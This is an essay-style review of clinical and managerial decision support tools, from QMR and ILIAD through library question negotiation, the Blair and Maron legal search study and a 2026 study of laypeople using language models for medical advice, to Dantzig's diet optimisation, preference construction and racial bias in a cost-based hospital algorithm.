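### What doctors expected from it

Before QMR went on sale, the team demonstrated it at annual meetings of the American College of Physicians and gave free copies to doctors who signed up for a tutorial of three half-days. Miller recalls that the doctors imagined functions the program didn't have, and hadn't imagined that a program could do some of the things QMR did. Both mistakes make a tool less useful, but the second is harder to discover, because a doctor who doesn't know that QMR can criticise a diagnosis has no reason to try that function.

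An hour's lecture did not fix this, even with highly capable doctors. Those who became long-term users had sat down with an experienced colleague, typed in the entries themselves and worked on problems that mattered to them. A company began marketing QMR in 1990, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation later bought it. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers were inadequately trained. He calls this a hypothesis, and one might expect it from someone who helped design the product, but the demonstrations make it plausible.

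### How often the programs were right

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR and three competing programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 hard cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, but on average only 19% to 37% of the listed diagnoses were relevant. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. They also suggested about two more per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant when they saw them. These additional suggestions are useful, provided that the user can recognise them among the irrelevant ones.

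A correct diagnosis far down a list is not much help. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Calgary tested the diagnostic program QMR on 154 patients who had been admitted to hospital with an undiagnosed illness and later received a proven diagnosis. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it separately entered what was known about each patient at referral. The correct diagnosis was among QMR's first five in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other. It was somewhere on the list in 65% of cases. For a woman with fever, nausea and pain in the lower abdomen, QMR listed over 200 possible diagnoses and ranked the correct one, an abscess near the ovary, 156th.

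Another team had found the correct diagnosis among QMR's first five in 93% of 27 published cases. That team entered all the information available by the end of each case, including the results of later investigations, while the Calgary physicians had only the early information. Differences between the patients probably explain some of the gap too. But the program may work best once most of the evidence is in, when the doctor needs it least.

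### Whether doctors did better with them

Testing a diagnostic program on its own doesn't show how it affects doctors, who might ignore good advice or be misled by bad advice. In *Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users*, Elstein, Friedman and colleagues (1996) therefore asked people to diagnose cases before and after using the program ILIAD. The study had only 16 participants, made up of six general internists, four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and six medical students. Each worked through nine cases from which the researchers had removed the decisive findings. ILIAD's lists included the correct diagnosis in 38% of cases, about midway between the residents' and the internists' results. In over 70% of cases, using ILIAD did not change where the correct diagnosis ranked on the user's own list.

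The larger study that followed had 216 participants at three medical centres, again a mixture of senior doctors, residents and students (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999, *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*). Each participant diagnosed nine hard cases, first alone and then with either ILIAD or QMR. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it.

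Users added the correct diagnosis after the consultation in 12% of cases and dropped a correct diagnosis they already had in 6%. That is a net gain of one correct diagnosis for roughly every 17 consultations on hard cases. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time, and some of the losses may have happened anyway.

Students gained more from the programs than residents and senior doctors did. This makes sense if the programs mostly supplied knowledge that experienced doctors already had. But it fits poorly with the idea of an expert in command of a tool, because the people best able to judge the advice benefited least from it.

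*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) examined how much the quality of the advice mattered. In the study, 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, used QMR to diagnose written cases. The cases came in three sets of eight, which differed in difficulty and in how good the program's information could be. The physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could give better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when it appeared on the screen, and they could tell useful suggestions from irrelevant ones.

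Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs think QMR worked by reminding physicians of diseases they already knew about, which fits the idea that it served as a checklist. Everyone in the study worked with the program, so the study can't show whether poor information did harm or just failed to help. But the result shows how much a doctor with full authority over the decision can still depend on what the program displays.

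The program's display depends in turn on the doctor using it. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and two colleagues studied 70 residents who had two to four hours of training and then two months of access to QMR. Each resident diagnosed four rare or unusual cases, first alone and then with the program, using it however they liked. The researchers had chosen cases in which a skilled user could get QMR to place the correct diagnosis among its first 20. Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. The residents also stuck strongly to their first ideas.

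This could happen in at least two ways. A resident who suspects a disease may enter the findings that point to it and leave out the rest, or may know more about that kind of case and describe it better. Either way, QMR helped least when the resident's own thinking had gone wrong, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. The oracle design gave some protection against this, because INTERNIST-1 prompted doctors for findings, which could include ones they had not thought relevant. Miller's redesign saved doctors a lot of time and gave them more control, but it probably removed some of that protection.

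A later trial supports the idea that help should sometimes come before the doctor asks for it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports an experiment in which 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they started gathering information. Others gave a diagnosis first, and then saw which alternatives they still couldn't rule out. GPs who saw the early list were six percentage points more accurate than those with no help, while the late list made no statistically significant difference. Like QMR's criticism function, the late list arrived after the doctor had formed an opinion.

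### Why so few doctors used them

In 1987, Schwartz and his colleagues wrote that few if any diagnostic programs had an active role as consultants to physicians, and they blamed the programs. They said that programs like INTERNIST-1 were not ready because they could not cope with the different ways a disease can appear, follow an illness as it developed or explain their conclusions. Later evaluations largely support this. For a diabetic patient in Calgary with fever and night sweats, QMR listed 85 possibilities, none of them correct, which would give a doctor good reason to distrust its next list. The patient had a blood infection, and the researchers thought a clinician would have recognised the signs of infection immediately.

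The systems' weaknesses only partly explain why doctors didn't use them more. ILIAD was about as accurate as a doctor near the end of training, and both ILIAD and QMR improved people's diagnoses on balance. Doctors would still occasionally ask a colleague with that record for an opinion, if only because asking takes a minute.

The effort of data entry is therefore a strong candidate explanation for why diagnostic systems fared poorly. QMR, ILIAD and Meditel's program for children were separate from the patient's record, so doctors had to type in information that was already recorded elsewhere. Systems for reminders and prescribing advice fared better, largely because hospitals built them into the electronic record, where doctors could use them with no extra effort. Todd and Benbasat described a similar trade-off between effort and quality. A language model that accepts plain prose removes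 much of the typing, so later studies of doctors using such models help to separate this explanation from the others.

But QMR had already removed some of the labour. A review in a family medicine journal suggests that this was not enough, because a doctor could like the program and still rarely have a question for it. *Software Reviews* (1997), by David Gaspar and Mark Ebell, describes QMR, then priced at $495, as easy to install and fairly simple to use, with an excellent search function. Yet the reviewer found few opportunities to use it in several weeks of testing. He had never seen most of the diseases it listed in 14 years of practice. QMR came from a department of internal medicine, and a hospital specialist would probably have found more use for it.

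Richard and colleagues think diagnostic expert systems are built on a mistaken idea of what doctors want. A finished recommendation intrudes on doctors' expertise and on their responsibility for their decisions. It also doesn't fit into an ordinary consultation, where the diagnosis is usually not a mystery. They suggest giving doctors the patient data they need, when they need it.

Doctors did not want help, but the experiments show that they sometimes needed it. In Friedman and colleagues' study, participants working alone left the correct diagnosis off their lists in about 60% of cases. The cases were deliberately hard and a third of the participants were students, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday practice. But hard cases in practice are not labeled as hard, and the GP trial's report questions designers' expectation that physicians will notice when they need advice. Doctors who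 have settled on a wrong diagnosis feel no more need for a consultation than if it were right.

The three explanations probably worked together. Consulting QMR took several minutes and helped only occasionally, even on hard cases, and doctors could not tell in advance which cases it would help with. Using it for every patient would have wasted most of the day. It was therefore reasonable for a busy doctor not to use it, although some patients would have been better off if she had. Greater accuracy or quicker data entry would have made QMR more worthwhile to consult, but doctors still would not have known when to consult it.

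Programs with a narrower job did better. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), Miller conceded that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but said that diagnostic systems in general, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. Schwartz and his colleagues had earlier mentioned programs that interpret lung function tests. Someone has chosen in advance the question such a program answers, and the test supplies most of the data, so the doctor has very little to formulate.

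The oracle approach also made a partial comeback. In 2000 the US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that preventable medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. Richard and colleagues recount that governments responded by promoting clinical guidelines and decision support. Developers built more reminders and alerts, which appear without the doctor asking, and more systems that recommend a diagnosis.

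## Can people ask a powerful tool the right question?

Unlike a program that only interprets lung function tests, a general-purpose tool leaves the user to choose the question. From the 1960s onwards, researchers who studied managers and library users found that choosing the question was harder than designers had assumed, and that people do much of this work before they use a computer.

### Knowing what to ask for

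In the 1960s, designers of company information systems usually asked managers what they wanted to know and built the systems to provide it. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), Russell Ackoff argued that most managers could not give a useful answer. A manager can say what information she needs only if she knows which decisions she ought to be making and has an adequate model of each, and Ackoff thought managers seldom did.

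One company he studied decided whether to make or buy each part when it first went into stock, and never reviewed the choice. Some decisions were up to twenty years old, even though the better choice could change with how busy the workshop was. A manager who doesn't realise that a decision is still open won't ask for data about it.

Managers who don't understand a decision well tend to play safe and ask for all the information they can get. Market researchers at an oil company asked its marketing managers what determined how much a service station would sell, and the managers named almost 70 variables. The researchers added about half as many again, compared them all with sales at existing stations, and found about 35 that were statistically significant. Another team then made better predictions with a single variable, traffic flow. It later explained sales by how much time customers thought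 they would lose by stopping, which also explained why nearly all the variables on the longer list mattered. The managers' list contained useful variables, but without the explanation nobody could tell which ones to ask for.

Ackoff concluded that people cannot specify the information a decision requires until someone has built and tested a model of that decision. This is a very demanding standard, and his evidence was a few cases from his own experience. His criticism was still influential. *A Critical Review of Decision Support Systems Foundational Articles* (Philips-Wren, Daly and colleagues, 2017) describes it as part of the background to Gorry and Scott Morton's 1971 framework.

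In another of Ackoff's cases, managers did not ask the right questions even though they were easy. A company division had bought about $2 million of equipment for a computerised stock control system and wanted to replace it with one that cost several times as much. Ackoff plotted the stock of one part over time on graph paper. The program was reordering the part when stock was at its maximum permitted level, because it used that level as the reorder point. More than half of the parts on his list had the same problem. By his rough calculation, the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. He thought the managers should have been able to ask the questions he asked, but that they felt incompetent to question a computer.

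### From a vague need to a query

Librarians deal with people who have at least got as far as asking for something. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), used long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to work out what happens before and after a person reaches the desk. He described four stages:

- The visceral need is the actual need, which the person has not expressed and may feel only as a vague dissatisfaction.
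- The conscious need is a description in the person's head, probably rambling and ambiguous.
- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question.
- The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to fit what she thinks the library can supply.

Suppose a woman feels uneasy about her elderly father. She realizes he has been unsteady since the winter, which could be because of his age, his tablets or his eyesight. She settles on the question of whether his blood pressure tablets could be making him dizzy. At the library she asks for a book about blood pressure drugs, because libraries lend books. If the real cause is a sleeping pill, even an excellent book on blood pressure drugs won't help, and the librarian can't tell this from her request.

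The librarians whom Taylor interviewed had learned to distrust a person's first request and work back from it to what the person needed. One recommended being "eternally suspicious". A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into research for a company's proposal on commercial aviation, and someone who wanted to verify a place name needed information on rat repellents. The librarians tried to establish the subject, the person's background and reason for asking, how the question related to the way the library organised its files, and what kind of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought the reason for asking was probably the most important of these, because people who cannot define what they want can often still explain why they want it, and the librarian can use that explanation to correct the request.

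Taylor admitted that there were no quantitative data on this process, and his account relies on librarians' descriptions of their own skill. He also asked some twenty students to record their own searches. One wanted to know how an amplifier in a particular digital memory unit worked. After running out of specific sources, the student asked instead how to analyse amplifiers of that general type, a question that suited the library better than the original need.

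Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, explained why even a thoughtful user with plenty of time may be unable to write a good query. Search systems looked for the document most similar to the request, which works if the user can describe the document that would help her. But she is making the request because she doesn't know something the document's author does, so her words may not match the document's. The page that would help the woman in the library names the sleeping pill, which she has no reason to mention. The paper called her condition an "anomalous state of knowledge", meaning she recognises that her knowledge is inadequate for her problem but can't specify what would fix it.

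They proposed that a system should ask users to describe the problem instead of the information they wanted. The computer would turn the description into a network of words, linking those that occurred near each other, and then use the network's structure to choose how to search. In their design study, the researchers judged from the shape of each network that ordinary matching seemed intuitively appropriate for only two of 35 people's needs. That doesn't show that the other 33 would have found better documents with the new method. Robert Oddy's earlier program, THOMAS, used no queries. It showed people documents and used their reactions to decide what to show next, so they only had to recognise something useful.

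### Choosing the right words

People who know what they are looking for still have to name it. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. If a designer files a recipe under her own favourite word for it, on average more than four out of five users will first look for it under another word.

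The remedy is for the system to accept many words for the same thing, because no single word, however well chosen, is enough. According to the paper's introduction, which the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, long lists of alternative names can multiply success rates by three to five. That would raise a 15% success rate to between 45% and 75%. Three of the same researchers later worked on a method that doesn't need anyone to write the lists. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, by Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, describes how the computer makes a large table of which words occur in which documents and reduces it to about a hundred underlying patterns. Documents about cars and documents about automobiles share many of their other words, so they end up close together, and a search for "car" can find documents that say "automobile".

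### The lawyers who thought they had found most of it

The vocabulary problem is more dangerous when a search partly succeeds than when it fails and the user has to try another word. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* with lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The case file of almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, was stored in STAIRS, an IBM system that could search the text for any word or combination of words.

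Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals translated them into searches. The paralegals could ask the lawyers for clarification as often as they liked. The lawyers read the results, marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for more searches if they weren't satisfied. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it had met this standard.

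Blair and Maron then calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves. Recall is much harder to measure because somebody has to find what the search missed. The researchers took random samples from parts of the file they thought likely to contain missed documents, and mixed the samples into the lawyers' reading without telling the lawyers.

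Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. If a request had 100 relevant documents, a typical search would return about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant, and miss the other 80 relevant ones. The true recall was probably lower, since the researchers sampled only part of the file. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches met the lawyers' standard.

The searches failed because people had described the same thing in too many ways. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident. Critics of those involved called it an "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. Their longest search for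 synonyms started with "trap correction" and led to "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and finally "air truck", all names for the same thing. They ran out of time after more than 40 hours and stopped looking.

The size of the file made this worse. A single common word could retrieve over 10,000 documents, so searchers added further words to get a manageable number, and each addition excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with a search that requires two words:

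- The searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7.
- The searcher thinks of the second word with probability 0.5, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.6.

If these events are independent, the chance of retrieving a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five words and a probability of 0.7 for each event, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. Words about the same subject tend to occur together, so the real chances would be somewhat higher, but adding words still reduces recall.

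Salton (1986) thought a better way of weighting search terms might have improved the results, though he agreed that STAIRS was state-of-the-art and typical of the systems in use. To check whether the paralegals were the problem, Blair and Maron had a lawyer run five of the searches. Average recall was 15% for the lawyer and 11% for the paralegals, but with so few searches the difference was not statistically significant.

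The lawyers were astonished by the results. They had known the case from the beginning, and when they saw a document twice, they almost always judged it the same way. But they could judge only the documents a search returned. Most of those were relevant, so the lawyers couldn't tell from the screen whether the search had found nearly all the relevant documents or only a fifth of them.

The experiment also shows a limit to Taylor's solution. The paralegals could question the lawyers freely, but a lawyer who had never seen the phrase "Roman circle method" could not have given it to them.

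### Does plain language remove the problem?

Today's language models can recognise that "accident" and "unfortunate situation" may refer to the same event, and people can write to them as they would to a colleague. This solves most of the vocabulary problem and frees users from typing the fixed phrases that QMR required, but they may still leave out what matters.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested this at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.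 Four other doctors supplied the list of conditions that counted as relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. They collected 600 responses in each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
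|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models could name a relevant condition nearly every time, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which didn't use the models, was about as good at choosing an action and significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right.

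Much of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. One participant whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

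Two participants with the headache scenario, which described bleeding around the brain, wrote very similar messages to GPT-4o. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a careful doctor would have asked about. Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency in the model, but the case also shows that the advice can depend on whether the user includes a single word.

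Incomplete questions are only part of the problem. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario but in only about 69% of conversations, a loss of 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which only 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions people finally listed were correct, so they barely improved on the model's list. One of Taylor's librarians noticed something similar in engineers, who would often take the first number on the pile when sources disagreed. Some of this second loss may also stem from incomplete questions, since a model with only some of the facts is likely to give a vaguer and less convincing list.

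It isn't clear why the control group did better. It may be because a health website describes several conditions and lets people recognise the one that fits, as THOMAS did with documents, whereas a chatbot replies to whatever they happen to tell it.

The participants were paid £2.25 to role-play, and real patients would have more reason to try hard. But the participants had every relevant fact written down in front of them, while a real patient might not have noticed some of the symptoms.

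The study took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, because the models already scored about 95% on their own. A newer model would have to do better there by drawing out the facts from users and explaining its answer well. Better medical judgement should help directly with choosing the right action, since the models did so only 56% of the time even with the full scenario.

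Doctors have some of the same trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. This weakens the idea that tedious data entry was the main obstacle for programs like QMR.

### Letting the tool ask

If users don't know which facts matter, a tool that can identify those facts could prompt for them. Doctors interview patients for this reason, and Bean and colleagues think that AI for patients will need the same skill. In their study, 16 conversations began with partial information, and in seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked and sometimes unprompted. The researchers didn't compare a model that interviews people with one that simply answers, so the study can't show how much better questioning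 by the model would have helped.

Bean and colleagues' study does show that a model meant to draw out the facts from patients needs testing on real people. They repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, which is much cheaper. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer could therefore build a model that draws out all the facts from simulated patients and still not know whether it can do so with someone who is worried, gives short answers and thinks the timing of their headache is unimportant.

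Asking the user questions should work best when the user has the missing fact and the tool can identify that fact as important. The woman in the library knows that her father takes a sleeping pill, and would mention it if asked for a list of his medicines. Medicine suits this approach unusually well because doctors have worked out over many years what to ask about a headache. A manager planning a new product has no established list of questions, and a tool may have less information than she does about what is unusual in her company.

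In the lawyers' case, the missing facts were in the documents, and nobody could supply them by answering questions. A modern system could read all 40,000 documents itself, so the searcher wouldn't have to guess their wording. But the lawyers would still have seen only what the system selected, and a list of mostly relevant documents would have reassured them just as much. Somebody would need to check a sample of the rejected documents to find out what the system had missed, which is how Blair and Maron discovered the problem. Their study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. AI could make such checks far cheaper, but users who believe a search is complete have little reason to order one.

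A tool also can't ask clarifying questions until the user asks it something. The managers who had not reviewed their make-or-buy decisions for twenty years had no query to clarify. An assistant that raised such matters unprompted could have helped them, but it would then have been choosing some of the questions itself.

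## Can people state an objective that a tool can safely optimise?

Someone who asks a tool a poor question may realise it from the answer and ask again. A poorly stated objective is harder to spot, because the tool uses it to compare thousands of possible plans and the user sees only the top-ranked one.

People usually give a computer an objective as part of an optimisation model. The model contains the things a planner can vary, the constraints every acceptable plan must meet, and one quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the cost formula in the factory experiments. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig devised an efficient method for solving linear programs, which are models whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums.

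Dantzig spent the Second World War planning for the US air force by hand. He told the interviewer Irv Lustig, in *George Dantzig*, that planners could not calculate the best plan, so they chose between plans using hundreds of subjective rules. A typical rule was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. Dantzig considered replacing all these rules with a single objective one of his main contributions. Planners could then consult the general much less often, but they had to write anything he would have objected to into the model in advance.

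### Dantzig's diet

One of the first problems Dantzig's method solved was finding the cheapest diet, chosen from 77 foods, that met nine nutritional requirements. The economist George Stigler had published a good answer in 1945, and clerks with desk calculators took about 120 working days to find one that was 24 cents a year cheaper. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes Stigler's explanation that dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because they also allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler had deliberately left these out, and said that nobody recommended his diet for anyone.

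In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He wanted to feel full, and as a stand-in for fullness he used the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. If x is the amount of each food and f is its dry weight per unit, the computer had to maximise

f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + fₙxₙ

while keeping the total under 1,500 calories a day and supplying enough of each nutrient. Dantzig entered data on more than 500 foods, and his wife Anne agreed to cook whatever the computer recommended.

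The first menu was plausible apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all its weight counted as filling. Dantzig decided vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The cubes are largely salt, which has weight but no calories, and the model had no limit on salt. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes a day. The computer then recommended two pounds of bran a day and, once he limited bran, two pounds of molasses. Anne then took some ideas from the menus and put him on her own diet, and he lost 22 pounds.

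These figures come from an essay Dantzig wrote in 1990. He told Lustig a version with a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two cubes, so the exact amounts are doubtful. In both versions, he learned from each absurd menu about a requirement he hadn't thought to write down, and he could add it and run the program again the next day. This was much easier than thinking of every requirement beforehand. It was also safe because the program only displayed a menu, whereas an agent with the same objective and the ability to buy groceries would have ordered the vinegar.

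But Dantzig could correct only the faults he noticed. He kept using dry weight to measure fullness, although soup is filling partly because of its water, so each time he added a limit, the computer chose the next food that scored well. It was easy to see that 200 bouillon cubes was a mistake, but a menu slightly short of some vitamin would have looked fine. Stigler had warned that scientists had probably not yet discovered all the nutrients people need. Conversable Economist points out that AI may also solve a badly stated problem in ways that are wrong but not obviously ridiculous.

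### Asking managers for their judgement

Dantzig could look up the calories in a food, but a marketing manager who wants to maximise profit has to know how sales would respond to advertising budgets she has never tried. In *Models and Managers* (1970), John Little proposed that model builders should ask the manager to estimate this. Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, recalls writing the paper in protest because managers practically never used the models that management scientists built for them. Many models left out something important because nobody had data on it.

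He called his alternative a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures that use both data and the manager's judgements to help her decide. It had to be simple, easy to control, easy to communicate with, adaptable to new information and complete on the important issues. It also had to be robust, by which he meant that it should be hard to get absurd answers from it.

To use ADBUDG, Little's advertising model, a manager estimates her brand's market share if advertising stopped, its share with unlimited advertising, the spending that would keep its share steady, and its share if spending rose by half. The model fits a curve to these estimates and uses it to predict the brand's share at any budget.

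Suppose she spends $1 million and has 40% of the market. She thinks her share would fall to 20% without advertising and could never exceed 60%. If she also thinks that spending $1.5 million would raise it to 48%, the curve predicts about 52% for $2 million. If each percentage point is worth $100,000, doubling the budget costs another $1 million and brings in an extra $1.2 million. But if her estimate for $1.5 million is 45%, the curve predicts only about 48% for $2 million. Doubling the budget then brings in about $800,000 and loses money, so lowering one guess by three points reverses the advice.

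In the 1979 study *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models*, Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin found that people made worse advertising decisions once they had the ADBUDG software. They also found that experience with a limited range of advertising budgets did not enable people to predict accurately outside that range. This is a serious problem for the method, since a manager mostly needs a model when she is considering something she hasn't done before.

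Other tests were more favourable. Besides McIntyre's laboratory study, *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models*, Little mentions two field experiments with control groups in which models that included people's estimates led to better decisions. So managers' estimates are sometimes good enough, though it's hard to know in advance when they will be.

According to Little, researchers lost interest in the question as more data became available. Supermarket scanners could measure how customers responded to a price cut, which was better than relying on a manager's guess. But scanner data can't show how much profit a company should give up this year for a better reputation in ten years, because that depends on what the company's managers want.

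### Preferences that depend on the question

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering a question about them, so the form of the question affects the answer.

In one study, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One typical pair was:

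- Safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth about nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and not lower it enough.

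The same thing happens with public policy. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people had to fill in a missing number, such as the cost of the more expensive programme, that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million when the real cost was $55 million evidently thought the programme wasn't worth that much. By this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

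The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections to the psychologists' experiments and designed new ones to address them, but still found such reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People's stated preferences may therefore be fairly reliable for a routine decision like reordering stock. Slovic's argument applies to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as which career to pursue or whether to have an operation.

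Preferences can also change while a person is deciding. Dan Simon and colleagues (2008) found that these changes were temporary, with preferences back at their starting point after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A tool that saves someone's preferences in the middle of a decision and keeps using them may soon be working towards something that person no longer wants.

Software that asks users for weights has a problem, because the right weights depend on the range of options. Suppose a city is choosing a site for a clinic based only on cost and patients' travel time. The software scores each site from 0 to 1 on both, multiplies the scores by the planner's weights and adds them up. The sites cost between $2 million and $10 million, and the planner weights cost and travel time at 50% each. Then the expensive sites drop out, leaving a range of $2 million to $3 million.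 The full scale for cost now covers $1 million instead of $8 million, so if the range of travel times stays the same, the weight on cost should fall to about 11%. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

The layout of the form also affects the weights people give. If the designer splits travel time into journeys by car, by bus and on foot, the planner sees four items instead of two. According to the model in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people start by giving every item in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. Cost would start at 25% instead of 50%, even though nothing about the clinic had changed.

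Slovic quotes a suggestion that designers of surveys about environmental values should work as "architects" who help people build a defensible preference, rather than "archaeologists" who uncover one. Designers of AI tools face the same choice. In the 2026 design for Bengio's Predictor, people set how much risk is tolerable, which requires them to weigh possible harm against benefit. They may well choose different limits depending on whether they enter a percentage or judge a series of concrete cases.

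### Reacting to proposed plans

Since the early 1970s, operations researchers have developed interactive methods that don't require the user to fix all the weights beforehand. The computer proposes a plan, the user says what she dislikes about it, and the computer uses her reaction to find another.

The clinic planner might first see the site with the shortest average journey, 15 minutes, at a cost of $9 million. She says she could accept 20 minutes. The computer makes this a constraint and finds the cheapest site that meets it, for $5 million. She thinks she can afford a little more, and asks for the shortest average journey available for $6 million. The computer finds a site with an average of 17 minutes, and she chooses it. She never has to say how many dollars a minute is worth, and she considers only trade-offs that are really available, which is easier than imagining them in the abstract.

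Dantzig did much the same with his menus. The method is good at revealing constraints that people forgot, and it lets them change their minds as they learn what is possible, which Peter Keen thought users of decision support would do.

Asking people to react to plans doesn't avoid the problem of constructed preferences. In the road safety study, people gave more weight to saving lives when they chose between whole programmes than when they filled in numbers. A planner who reacts to plans will probably end up with a safer and more expensive road than one who enters weights, and it isn't obvious which road she really prefers. Her reactions also depend on what the screen shows. If it shows only cost and travel time, she has no chance to object that the site floods.

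### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The best-documented case of a bad objective comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that helped a large hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The programme was meant to help patients with complex health needs, but the software's objective was to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

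Cost was a reasonable stand-in because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and worse treatment by doctors.

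The software automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

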